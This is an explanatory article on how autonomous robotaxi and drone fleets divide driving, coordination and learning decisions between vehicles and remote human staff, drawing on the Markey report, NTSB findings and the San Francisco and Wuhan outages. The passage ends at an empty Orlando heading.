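# Central and distributed control of autonomous vehicle and drone fleets, and the governance of what they learn from overrides

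## What a fleet decides centrally and what each vehicle decides

An autonomous vehicle fleet is a group of cars, trucks or drones that one operator runs as a single service, with no driver or pilot on board. The most familiar are fleets of robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers inside a fixed area, usually one city. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, led that business in the United States in 2025, and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai led it in China. Drone fleets deliver urgent supplies and inspect hard-to-reach places. In all of these fleets, onboard computers do most of the driving or flying, people help remotely when the computers get stuck, and engineers change the software for the whole fleet. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars,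 says UN* (2026), and its officials expect them to take effect in January 2027.

### One car at a blocked lane

A robotaxi on a two-way street comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, and the only way past is over the centre line. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software on the car that perform the whole driving task within set conditions, stops the car. The ADS cannot tell whether the van will leave in ten seconds or twenty minutes, so it sends a request to a remote centre, where a person looks at the camera images and proposes a path around the van. The ADS checks that path against its sensor readings and then takes it or rejects it. Whoever has the final say, the person or the ADS, makes the driving decision, meaning the choice of what this one car does now.

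A cyclist is coming toward the car, and a second robotaxi from the same operator has pulled up behind it. The coordination decision is who goes first. The cars could settle this by sensing what the others do, much as human drivers do by looking. Alternatively, the two robotaxis could exchange messages, or a company server could give both of them an order of passing.

After the car passes the van, a record of the event remains. Engineers then make the learning decision, which is whether to ignore the record or use it to change the software so that every car in the fleet goes round stopped vans sooner. Most of the people this decision affects were nowhere near the first van. If the engineers change the software, some weeks later a car in another city will pull out around a van that stopped for a different reason, perhaps to let a child cross.

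The person in the remote centre was giving remote assistance, in which a distant human answers questions or suggests a path while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the human directly controls steering, braking or acceleration. Writers on the subject often treat the two as the same. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Ryan Hoque's summary of research on robot fleets at Berkeley, lists Waymo's remote staff as an example of "teleoperation". According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff do no remote driving and do not watch any car continuously. They answer requests from the ADS, which can reject their suggestions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported one exception, which the company described to American legislators. A special team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla's remote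 operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that draws on replies from seven American companies.

An override is an event in which a human replaces, corrects or blocks what the vehicle would have done, so plenty of remote assistance involves no override. For example, the agent may only confirm the ADS's existing plan to pass the van on the left. If the ADS would have waited and the agent sends it around the van, that is an override, and the record now contains a disagreement between a person and a machine. The disagreement makes the record interesting to learn from but also risky, since either the agent or the ADS may have been wrong.

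Arbitration means deciding which instruction governs when two sources differ. All seven companies assured the senator that their ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on an agent's wrong information. When a vehicle cannot continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. A car typically pulls over to the side of the road, while a drone has to land before its battery runs down.

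### Who can make each decision

Under central control, one body or server makes a decision for many vehicles, while under distributed control each vehicle decides for itself or by exchanging messages with others. In a federated system, several independent bodies share the decision through a common protocol. Drone operators can work this way for strategic deconfliction, which means comparing their planned flights and removing overlaps before take-off.

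An operator can choose separately how to make each of the three decisions. With three ways of making each, there are 27 possible combinations, but most are of little practical interest. The four below are illustrations and do not describe particular services.

| Driving | Coordination | Learning | A car | A drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Distributed | Central | A robotaxi passes a van and yields to a cyclist on its own; the operator sends new software to every car | An inspection drone steers round a crane and avoids other drones by radio; the operator updates all its drones |
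| Distributed | Federated | Central | Rival robotaxi companies share street closures through a common protocol; each trains only its own fleet | A delivery drone flies itself; operators clear overlapping routes before take-off; each retrains its own fleet |
| Distributed | Central | Federated | An airport server admits robotaxis to the pick-up zone in turn; several companies pool reports of near misses | A building-site server gives each drone a time slot; several operators pool reports of near misses |
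| Central | Central | Central | A depot server steers every car to a charging bay, and its owner refines the steering for all of them | One computer sets every path in a light show, and its owner refines the paths after each show |

Robotaxi services mostly sit near the top row. *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's outlook on electric cars, describes them as "centralised fleets" that companies monitor, analyse and improve through software updates. "Centralised" is a good description of how these fleets learn but a poor one of how the vehicles drive.

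Central control also suits coordination poorly, partly because the fleets are sparse. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, spread over more than 860 square kilometres, or roughly 1.4 cars per square kilometre. Nearly everything a Waymo car has to coordinate with is someone else's car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, none of which a company server can direct.

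The cars in a fleet make their driving decisions separately but not independently, because they all run the same policy, the learned function that maps what a vehicle senses to what it does. Whoever wrote the policy made most of each driving decision in advance. If three thousand cars each meet a van, and the vans look alike, the cars will make similar decisions. Robohub's summary distinguishes a fleet from a swarm by this shared policy. A swarm's robots coordinate towards a common objective in a shared environment, while a fleet "simultaneously executes a shared policy in distinct parallel environments".

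*Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) distinguishes operational control from meaningful human control. Operational control is the ability to work the vehicle's actuators, such as the brakes and the steering. Meaningful human control requires that the system respond to human reasons, and that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. That person may be a driver, a designer or an employee in a control centre. On this view, an engineer who has never touched the car can have more control over what it does at the van than the agent who is watching the van through the car's cameras.

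In their fleet model, the Berkeley researchers assume that robots work in independent environments. That holds for mechanical arms at separate bins, but not for two robotaxis behind the same van. Learning to pull out sooner may help either car on its own but cause problems if both do it. A decision about what the cars learn can therefore disrupt how they are coordinated, even where different bodies are responsible for learning and coordination.

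### How long each decision can wait

Collision avoidance runs on milliseconds. Remote help takes seconds to minutes. A change to the whole fleet takes days to weeks, as a rough order of magnitude, because engineers have to gather events, retrain the policy, test it and send it out as an over-the-air update, that is, new software delivered through a network. A centre can make a decision for a vehicle only if the message out, the deliberation and the message back all fit into the time that the situation allows:

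$$t_{\text{out}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{back}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

Suppose a child runs into the road ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. The car will cover that distance in about three quarters of a second. Waymo gives a median delay of roughly 150 milliseconds each way to its American centres, so a message and its reply would take about 0.3 seconds, during which the car would travel four metres. The remote agent would also need time to react. Calvert and colleagues cite a finding that drivers sitting inside an automated car need between 2 and 26 seconds to take over, and a remote agent who has just been dealing with another car is unlikely to be faster. Faster networks would not help much, since the person accounts for most of the delay. A server with no person involved could sometimes respond in time, but the car would still need to be able to brake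 on its own when the connection fails.

At the blocked lane, the car has stopped and there are minutes to decide, which is long enough for a person hundreds of miles away to take part. Besides reducing risk, a minimal risk condition can therefore turn a decision that the vehicle would have to make at once into one that can wait for somebody else. The drawback is a stationary car in the road, which is tolerable for one car but much less so when many stop together.

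Operators can decide minutes ahead, centrally or through a federated system, which drone takes which route or which taxi serves which street, but the vehicles decide which of them yields in the next second. Experience with drones supports this division, though the evidence is old. Calvert and colleagues cite work from 2013 and 2014 that put the accident rate of unmanned aircraft at about 100 times that of piloted general aircraft, and they attribute most of the problem to poorly designed controls and displays. The successful drone operations stayed in sheltered settings, where a human operator had strategic control and automation handled part of the task.

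Learning does not have to happen that quickly. Several weeks are enough for one company to choose a change, and could be enough for a regulator or a group of rivals to review it. Collision avoidance has to happen on the vehicle for physical reasons, but those reasons don't determine who should decide what the fleet learns. Any argument for central learning has to rest on other grounds, such as the value of pooled data or the ease of holding one body responsible.

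### How many vehicles, and how many people

Human attention also limits central control. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The American half includes the team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

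The same fleet was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 1 minute 45 seconds per ride. The real average must be lower, since agents are sometimes idle. Outsiders cannot work out how much lower, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff step in. The staffing ratio alone therefore doesn't show how much a company's cars depend on its remote staff.

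The Berkeley researchers propose a measure that would capture both, which they call the return on human effort:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{R}{1+H}\right]$$

*M* is the number of humans and *N* the number of robots. *R* is the total reward, which measures how well all the robots do their tasks over a period, and *H* is the total human effort over the same period. The E in front denotes an average over the ways the period could go. To find *H*, the researchers count the ones in a table of ones and zeros that assigns humans to robots at each moment. For a given number of humans and robots, the score rises when the robots do better work or need less help. The table depends on the state of every robot at once, so the choice of who gets help is central even where the driving is distributed. The researchers tested 100 simulated robots with 10 algorithms standing in for humans, and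 four robot arms with two people in the laboratory. Those ratios, 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, are well below Waymo's 43 to 1, though advising a stopped car is a different job from steering an arm.

The IEA counted 8,000 robotaxis in around 20 cities worldwide in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. The Straits Times gave the same figure for China and the United States combined. The discrepancy probably matters little, because few commercial services operated outside those two countries. The IEA names Dubai and Abu Dhabi as exceptions.

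That count is already out of date. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put Waymo at 4,000 cars in October 2026, up from about 700 in the spring of 2023. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026), and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (Huxiu, 2026), though that figure may include vehicles other than taxis. These three companies together have more than 8,500 vehicles, without Baidu or Tesla. The best recent figure for Tesla is weak, because it counts registered vehicles, which need not be in service. *Robotaxi au Texas* (Tesla Mag, 2026) found 1,302 Tesla vehicles in the Texas public register on 11 November, five more than Waymo had there.

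Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro. At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty at all times. The IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide in 2035. At the same ratio, those would need between 16,000 and 70,000 agents. Operators can hire those people or make cars that need less help, and records of past overrides are the obvious data for improving the cars. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to learn from overrides quickly, whether or not anyone has checked that the human was right.

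## How a vehicle and a remote operator settle a decision

Most of what outsiders know about how a driverless vehicle and its remote staff reach a decision comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions each to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office followed up with more questions and based its report on the answers. Two of the report's five findings concern who the remote staff are, which is a matter for licensing law. Waymo is the only company that employs them overseas and the only one where a substantial share lack an American driving licence. The other three findings bear directly on arbitration, covering how often the staff step in, how long messages take to arrive, and whether a vehicle really ignores bad advice.

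The letters are the companies' own accounts, and outside checks are rare. TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and, according to Waymo's summary, confirmed that it followed industry best practice.

### From the request to the answer

In all seven fleets, the vehicle normally starts the exchange. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as a typical trigger. May Mobility's vehicles send a request before doing anything outside their pre-approved driving behaviour. If a Motional car meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops, then sends a description of the scene and a plan. Waymo's ADS sends a request whenever more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed, and keeps working on the problem while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS resolves the vast majority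 of its requests before an agent answers.

The ADS requests help only when it detects that it is uncertain, so it sends no request when it makes a mistake with high confidence. At Waymo, nobody is monitoring the car who might notice the mistake.

Software then assigns the request to a person. Waymo's system matches it to an available agent certified for that type of task, and Tesla's operators cannot connect to a car unless the software assigns it to them. Companies differ in what they show the person. Zoox's tool shows what the ADS detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do next. Motional shows its agents feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Showing the agent the vehicle's plan saves time, though it probably also makes approving it the easiest response.

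Remote operators may give answers ranging from a single word to a route. Waymo's agents check whether a cabin is clean or occupied, answer questions about the scene and suggest paths around obstacles. A Motional agent can approve the car's plan or propose another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up lane.

Next, the ADS checks the suggestion. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay it. Motional's checks the surroundings at the moment of execution and will not proceed if an object is in the planned path. A video in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) shows a car holding back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The ADS is right to wait, because its view of the road is newer than the agent's. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the lane, and the car does so.

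If the operator doesn't respond, the vehicle has to handle the situation on its own. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if a specialist never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car that loses its connection keeps driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. Motional's cars stay in a minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to them. At Waymo, the exchange takes seconds on average, but it would take longer if many cars requested help at once and overloaded the operators.

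Markey asked all seven companies how often their vehicles call for help and what proportion of sessions end with human input that alters the vehicle's plan. All seven withheld both figures. The second matters most for fleet learning because it is close to an override rate. Waymo said both figures were trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of the ADS, which resolves many of them alone. That is a fair objection to publishing the first figure by itself, but it does not apply to the second. May Mobility said such figures could be misleading because companies do not measure them in a standard way.

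Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. Its cars have probably become better at getting around these obstacles. But the figures don't show that the cars request help less often, because a category's share can fall while total requests rise.

### How much authority the person has

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox allow their remote staff only to give advice. All five describe the ADS as in control throughout. Nuro calls it the only driver and operator of the vehicle in driverless mode, and Motional holds it responsible for the entire driving task even while an agent is helping. "Responsible" is used here in the engineering sense, to identify the component that steers and brakes, which doesn't settle who should be held accountable for the result.

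Waymo makes the same claim, with one addition. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. The tool is hard to classify because the agent decides that the car should move and roughly where, which is more than advice, but cannot steer freely or speed up. Waymo does not explain whether the ADS can reject the prompt.

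Tesla gives its remote operators the most authority. They can give advice, change the car's path or destination, order a short nudge forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive the car themselves. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less (elsewhere in the letter, only from a standstill), and only if the ADS grants access. The software then caps the speed at 10 miles per hour. The car also checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems. Tesla calls these limits a "safety envelope". They restrict how hard the car can hit something, but Tesla's list of conditions, which may be incomplete, does not include a check for obstacles.

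Tesla's remote operators have crashed cars while driving them. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two collisions in Austin, Texas, from the records of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In July 2025 a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 an operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour, just under the speed cap. Neither car had passengers, and both had a safety monitor behind the wheel who did not prevent the crash. *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026) reports another collision, with a tree stump, as the first that Tesla attributed to a remote operator in a filing. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes what is probably the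 same filing. These crashes were minor, and we can't calculate a crash rate from them because Tesla has not disclosed how many times its operators have taken over.

Tesla allows remote driving, and Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, reports that Baidu and WeRide use it in China.

Tesla allows remote driving because a stuck car can otherwise only wait for somebody to arrive. In early 2026 a stuck Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Delaying an ambulance by a few minutes can easily do more harm than damaging a fence. Advice is sometimes enough to move a car if its automated driving system (ADS) is working. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries,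 a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The hard cases are those in which the ADS itself has failed, because it can't then be relied on to follow advice.

### What a delay costs

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the command arrives a moment later still. While the picture travels out, the person reacts and the command travels back, the car covers a distance of

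$$d = v\,(t_{\text{out}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{back}})$$

where *v* is its speed. Take a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, which is Waymo's median for its centres abroad. The two journeys add up to half a second, and a car at 25 miles per hour travels about 5.6 metres in that time, before any allowance for human reaction. If the person needs one second to react, the total is nearly 17 metres. Waymo does not let anyone drive its cars this way, and the calculation helps to explain why.

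At Tesla's cap of 10 miles per hour, a car would travel 6.7 metres during the same delay and reaction time, and at Waymo's creeping speed of 2 miles per hour, it would travel 1.3 metres. A low speed limit therefore removes much of the need for a faster network, but not all of it, because 6.7 metres is still longer than a car.

The delays that the companies gave to Markey's office are below.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
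|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the United States, 250 ms abroad | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Markey's office stresses that the delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance. The companies differ less than the range suggests, however. Motional's slow outward leg and quick return add up to 380 milliseconds, slightly less than Nuro's 400 if Nuro's delay is the same in both directions. Tesla's missing figure matters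 most, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive vehicles remotely.

These numbers hardly matter for advice to a stopped car, because Waymo's foreign centres add a tenth of a second each way to an exchange that takes seconds, and the agent spends most of that time looking and thinking. The scene can change in those seconds, as it did with the cyclist, but a check when the car acts on the advice can deal with that. Markey also asked how long a vehicle waits before a human begins to help, which would have been a more useful figure. The closest answer in the letters is Waymo's "matter of seconds".

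The senator's office makes a better point when it argues that a vehicle relies on its remote staff if it pulls over when it cannot reach them. The companies reply that the vehicle can always reach safety alone. Both can be true, because a car may need no help to avoid a crash and still need help to finish its trip. The blocked ambulance shows that a stopped car waiting for help can be a danger to people outside it.

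### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so Texas law required drivers approaching from either direction to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

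The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), its preliminary account of case HWY26FH007, describes what happened next. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle went by in the lane to the car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

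Markey's office cites the case as grounds to doubt the companies' assurances. It asks whether the agent held an American licence, whether the agent was looking at an old picture, and why the car followed the advice. The third question is the important one, because the first two point to unlikely explanations. The agent worked in Michigan, and the office's own findings place Waymo's unlicensed staff overseas. The car was standing still, and another vehicle had time to pass between the car's question and the agent's answer, so a transmission delay of a fraction of a second can hardly have mattered. Visibility was not poor either, since the NTSB records clear weather and daylight.

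The NTSB has given the order of events but has not determined a probable cause. Its inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and so would finish in early 2027. The ADS might conceivably have started moving whatever the agent answered. CBS News counted at least two dozen such violations by Waymo cars in Austin, and the NTSB has described the remote agent's part in only this one. The violations continued after Waymo's software recall of December 2025, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March. NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

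Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars do better than human drivers around school buses, and cited more than 10,000 violations a year by humans in the Austin district. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were not Waymo's. But Waymo's fleet is a tiny part of Austin's traffic, and the two totals cannot be compared without knowing how often each group met a stopped bus.

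### What a veto can catch

The companies' promises to ignore dangerous advice vary more than Markey's office suggests. Zoox makes the strongest promise, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo's ADS can refuse any guidance that it "deems unsafe", so the promise depends on the ADS's own judgement. Tesla's letter describes the safety envelope and contains no promise to reject unsafe advice, though Tesla may have made one in later correspondence with the office.

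The answer from Novi would have been hard to recognise as unsafe. The agent answered a factual question, and the ADS chose the path itself. A check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong with that path, since the bus was on the other side of the road and the car's own lane was clear. The law makes drivers stop in case, for example, a child runs out from behind the bus. The check that held the car back for the cyclist would have let it go here, because it only compares a route with the objects that the sensors detect, and the mistake in Austin was about whether a rule applied.

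The ADS could in principle have rejected the answer as false, but it had asked precisely because its own reading was in doubt. Suppose that it put the probability of active signals at *p*, and that agents give the wrong answer to such questions with probability *e*. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$\frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

With invented figures of *p* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.01, this comes to 1%. If the ADS started out 90% sure of the signals, it would end up about 8% sure. If the software treats the more likely reading as settled, it will follow the agent in both cases. The more reliable the agents are in general, the less the ADS will resist them when they are wrong.

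A veto can still be useful for questions of this kind. An 8% chance of driving past a bus as children board is far too high when the alternative is to wait a minute, so an ADS that weighed the consequences would stay stopped. A company could also let the car act at once on any answer that makes it more cautious, but require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases it from a legal duty to stop. This would mean longer waits and more staff. Waymo has not published how its ADS weighs an agent's answer against its own reading of the scene, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a safeguard failed or did not exist.

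The exchange also makes it hard to distinguish help from an override. If the car would otherwise have stayed put, the agent overrode it, but may not have known this because they had only a yes-or-no question about a bus.

Waymo logs every interaction, audits the logs and scores its agents on correctness and handling time. In this case the school district also reported the event, and its bus carried cameras that record passing vehicles. Most wrong answers will have no outside evidence like this, so only the company's own audit can keep them out of the training data. Motional's letter describes how human-reviewed path plans can become "high-confidence training data" for its whole fleet, but the wrong "No" from Novi also came from a human reviewer.

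## What happens when many vehicles need help or lose contact at once

The wrong answer from Novi affected one car, but late or missing answers can affect hundreds, because all the cars in a fleet depend on the same agents, servers and networks. In San Francisco in December 2025, the agents had more requests than they could answer. In Wuhan in March 2026, the fault seems to have been in the company's central systems.

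### How the queue forms

A remote centre can be small because cars normally get stuck at different times and for unrelated reasons. Waymo had roughly 3,000 cars and 70 agents in February 2026. If each car sent one request an hour and each request kept an agent busy for 30 seconds (both figures are invented for illustration), 50 requests would arrive each minute and the agents could clear 140. They would be busy for little more than a third of their time.

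Chance alone would almost never overload this centre. If requests are independent, the number arriving in a minute has a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of the average, 50), so 140 in one minute would be nearly 13 standard deviations above the average. But a blackout affects every car in the area, so their requests are no longer independent. If every car in the fleet sends a request every 20 minutes, 150 arrive each minute and the queue grows by 10 a minute.

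The queue eventually levels off, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Let *N* be the number of cars, *c* the number of requests that the agents can clear per minute, and *T* the minutes that a car drives between getting an answer and sending its next request. Once every agent is busy, the centre can keep only *cT* cars moving, so the number standing still is

$$N_{\text{stopped}} = N - cT$$

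| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute at first | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 | About 25 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 150 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 2,300 | 16 minutes |

Once the centre is overloaded, the number of stopped cars depends heavily on how often each car requests help. Going from one request every 20 minutes to one every 10 doubles the requests but multiplies the number of stopped cars by eight. With a request every five minutes, doubling the staff to 140 agents would still leave 1,600 cars stopped. Software that halved each car's requests would have the same effect as doubling the staff, and a company can't hire and train 70 more people during a blackout.

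The real situation is probably worse than the formula predicts. Stopped cars block the road, so other cars meet more unusual situations and send more requests. If the same agents serve several cities, a blackout in one can also delay answers in the others.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the ADS sometimes also asks a remote agent to confirm that it should go, and the car waits for the answer. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

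Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger service in driverless cars. It had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first signals failed at about noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. On the invented figures above, 829 cars would keep all 70 agents busy if each sent a request every six minutes, even with no requests from other cities. A car crossing a blacked-out district could easily reach dark signals more often than that, though it does not request confirmation at every one. Waymo's account does not include the number of agents on duty or the length of the queue.

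Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars by hand. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes cars that were stuck in traffic, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers, gives the city's account. The agency found 42 reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., the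 city messaged the companies to keep away from a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car still blocked a fire unit there, and a dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers called that hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The hotline is for cases in which remote assistance has not moved a car, so it was slow when the city most needed it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road.

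Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension stops new rides, but the cars still have to return, and many of them probably had to cross more dark junctions on the way. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and a blocked car can't move until the one ahead does, even if a remote agent answers it first. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), someone may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

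The clearest harm on record involved the ambulance. SFMTA concedes that its records do not separate harm caused by the cars from harm caused by the blackout, and that the large majority of that day's 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless vehicles.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but the rule that made them wait was also software. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young. They were sensible for a small fleet but became a hazard as it grew, and Waymo says it is now adapting them to its present scale.

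Three days after the blackout, Waymo announced that it was already sending out a fleet-wide update. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and request fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. Waymo sensibly chose to raise *T* in the formula and leave *c* alone. The update gives each car more freedom at the junction, but it relies on Waymo to mark the region centrally. If Waymo draws the region wrongly, every car inside it gets the same wrong context. Waymo has given no test results for the change.

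No regulator appears to have published a finding of its own on the blackout. San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a fleet. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could be much harder than the blackout because it might overload the agents, cut the phone network and close the roads vehicles use to return, all at the same time.

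### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Waymo's cars could still drive but were waiting for permission. In Wuhan, the central Chinese city where Baidu's Apollo Go had its largest driverless operation, the cars apparently could not move at all. On the evening of 31 March, many of them stopped in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure", which a traffic officer said had affected at least 100 cars (Reuters, 2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Fortune, 2026).

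Passengers' accounts of the emergency button differ. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose car hesitated, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen promised staff within about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the button, reached an employee within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system hung up each time, and the passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

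The police said nobody was hurt, but reports disagree on whether there were collisions. EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) says there were none, while CarExpert, citing the trade publication Automotive World, links at least three to the stoppage.

There is no official explanation beyond "system failure". Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. In July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily wrote in September that Apollo Go still had not. 凤凰网科技 describes the event as a fault in the company's cloud servers. People in the industry suggested to The Paper, another Chinese outlet, that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check in the cars. Both accounts could be true,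 since a server fault could have made every car fail the same check.

The missing explanation matters because the possible causes call for different remedies. If the cars lost contact with the servers, Baidu should let them drive to a safe place without a connection. If the servers sent the cars a faulty instruction, a better connection would not have helped, and the cars would need a way to reject the instruction. More agents would have helped little in either case.

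Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. On 29 April Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle licences nationwide, though Reuters could not verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start pilot projects or enter new cities. One company's fault in one city therefore held back its rivals too, although Pony.ai and WeRide kept running their existing services. Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June, and by 23 July some cities were issuing permits again. By early August people could hail Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts away from the busy centre, though some users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

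### Orlando, 21 December 2024

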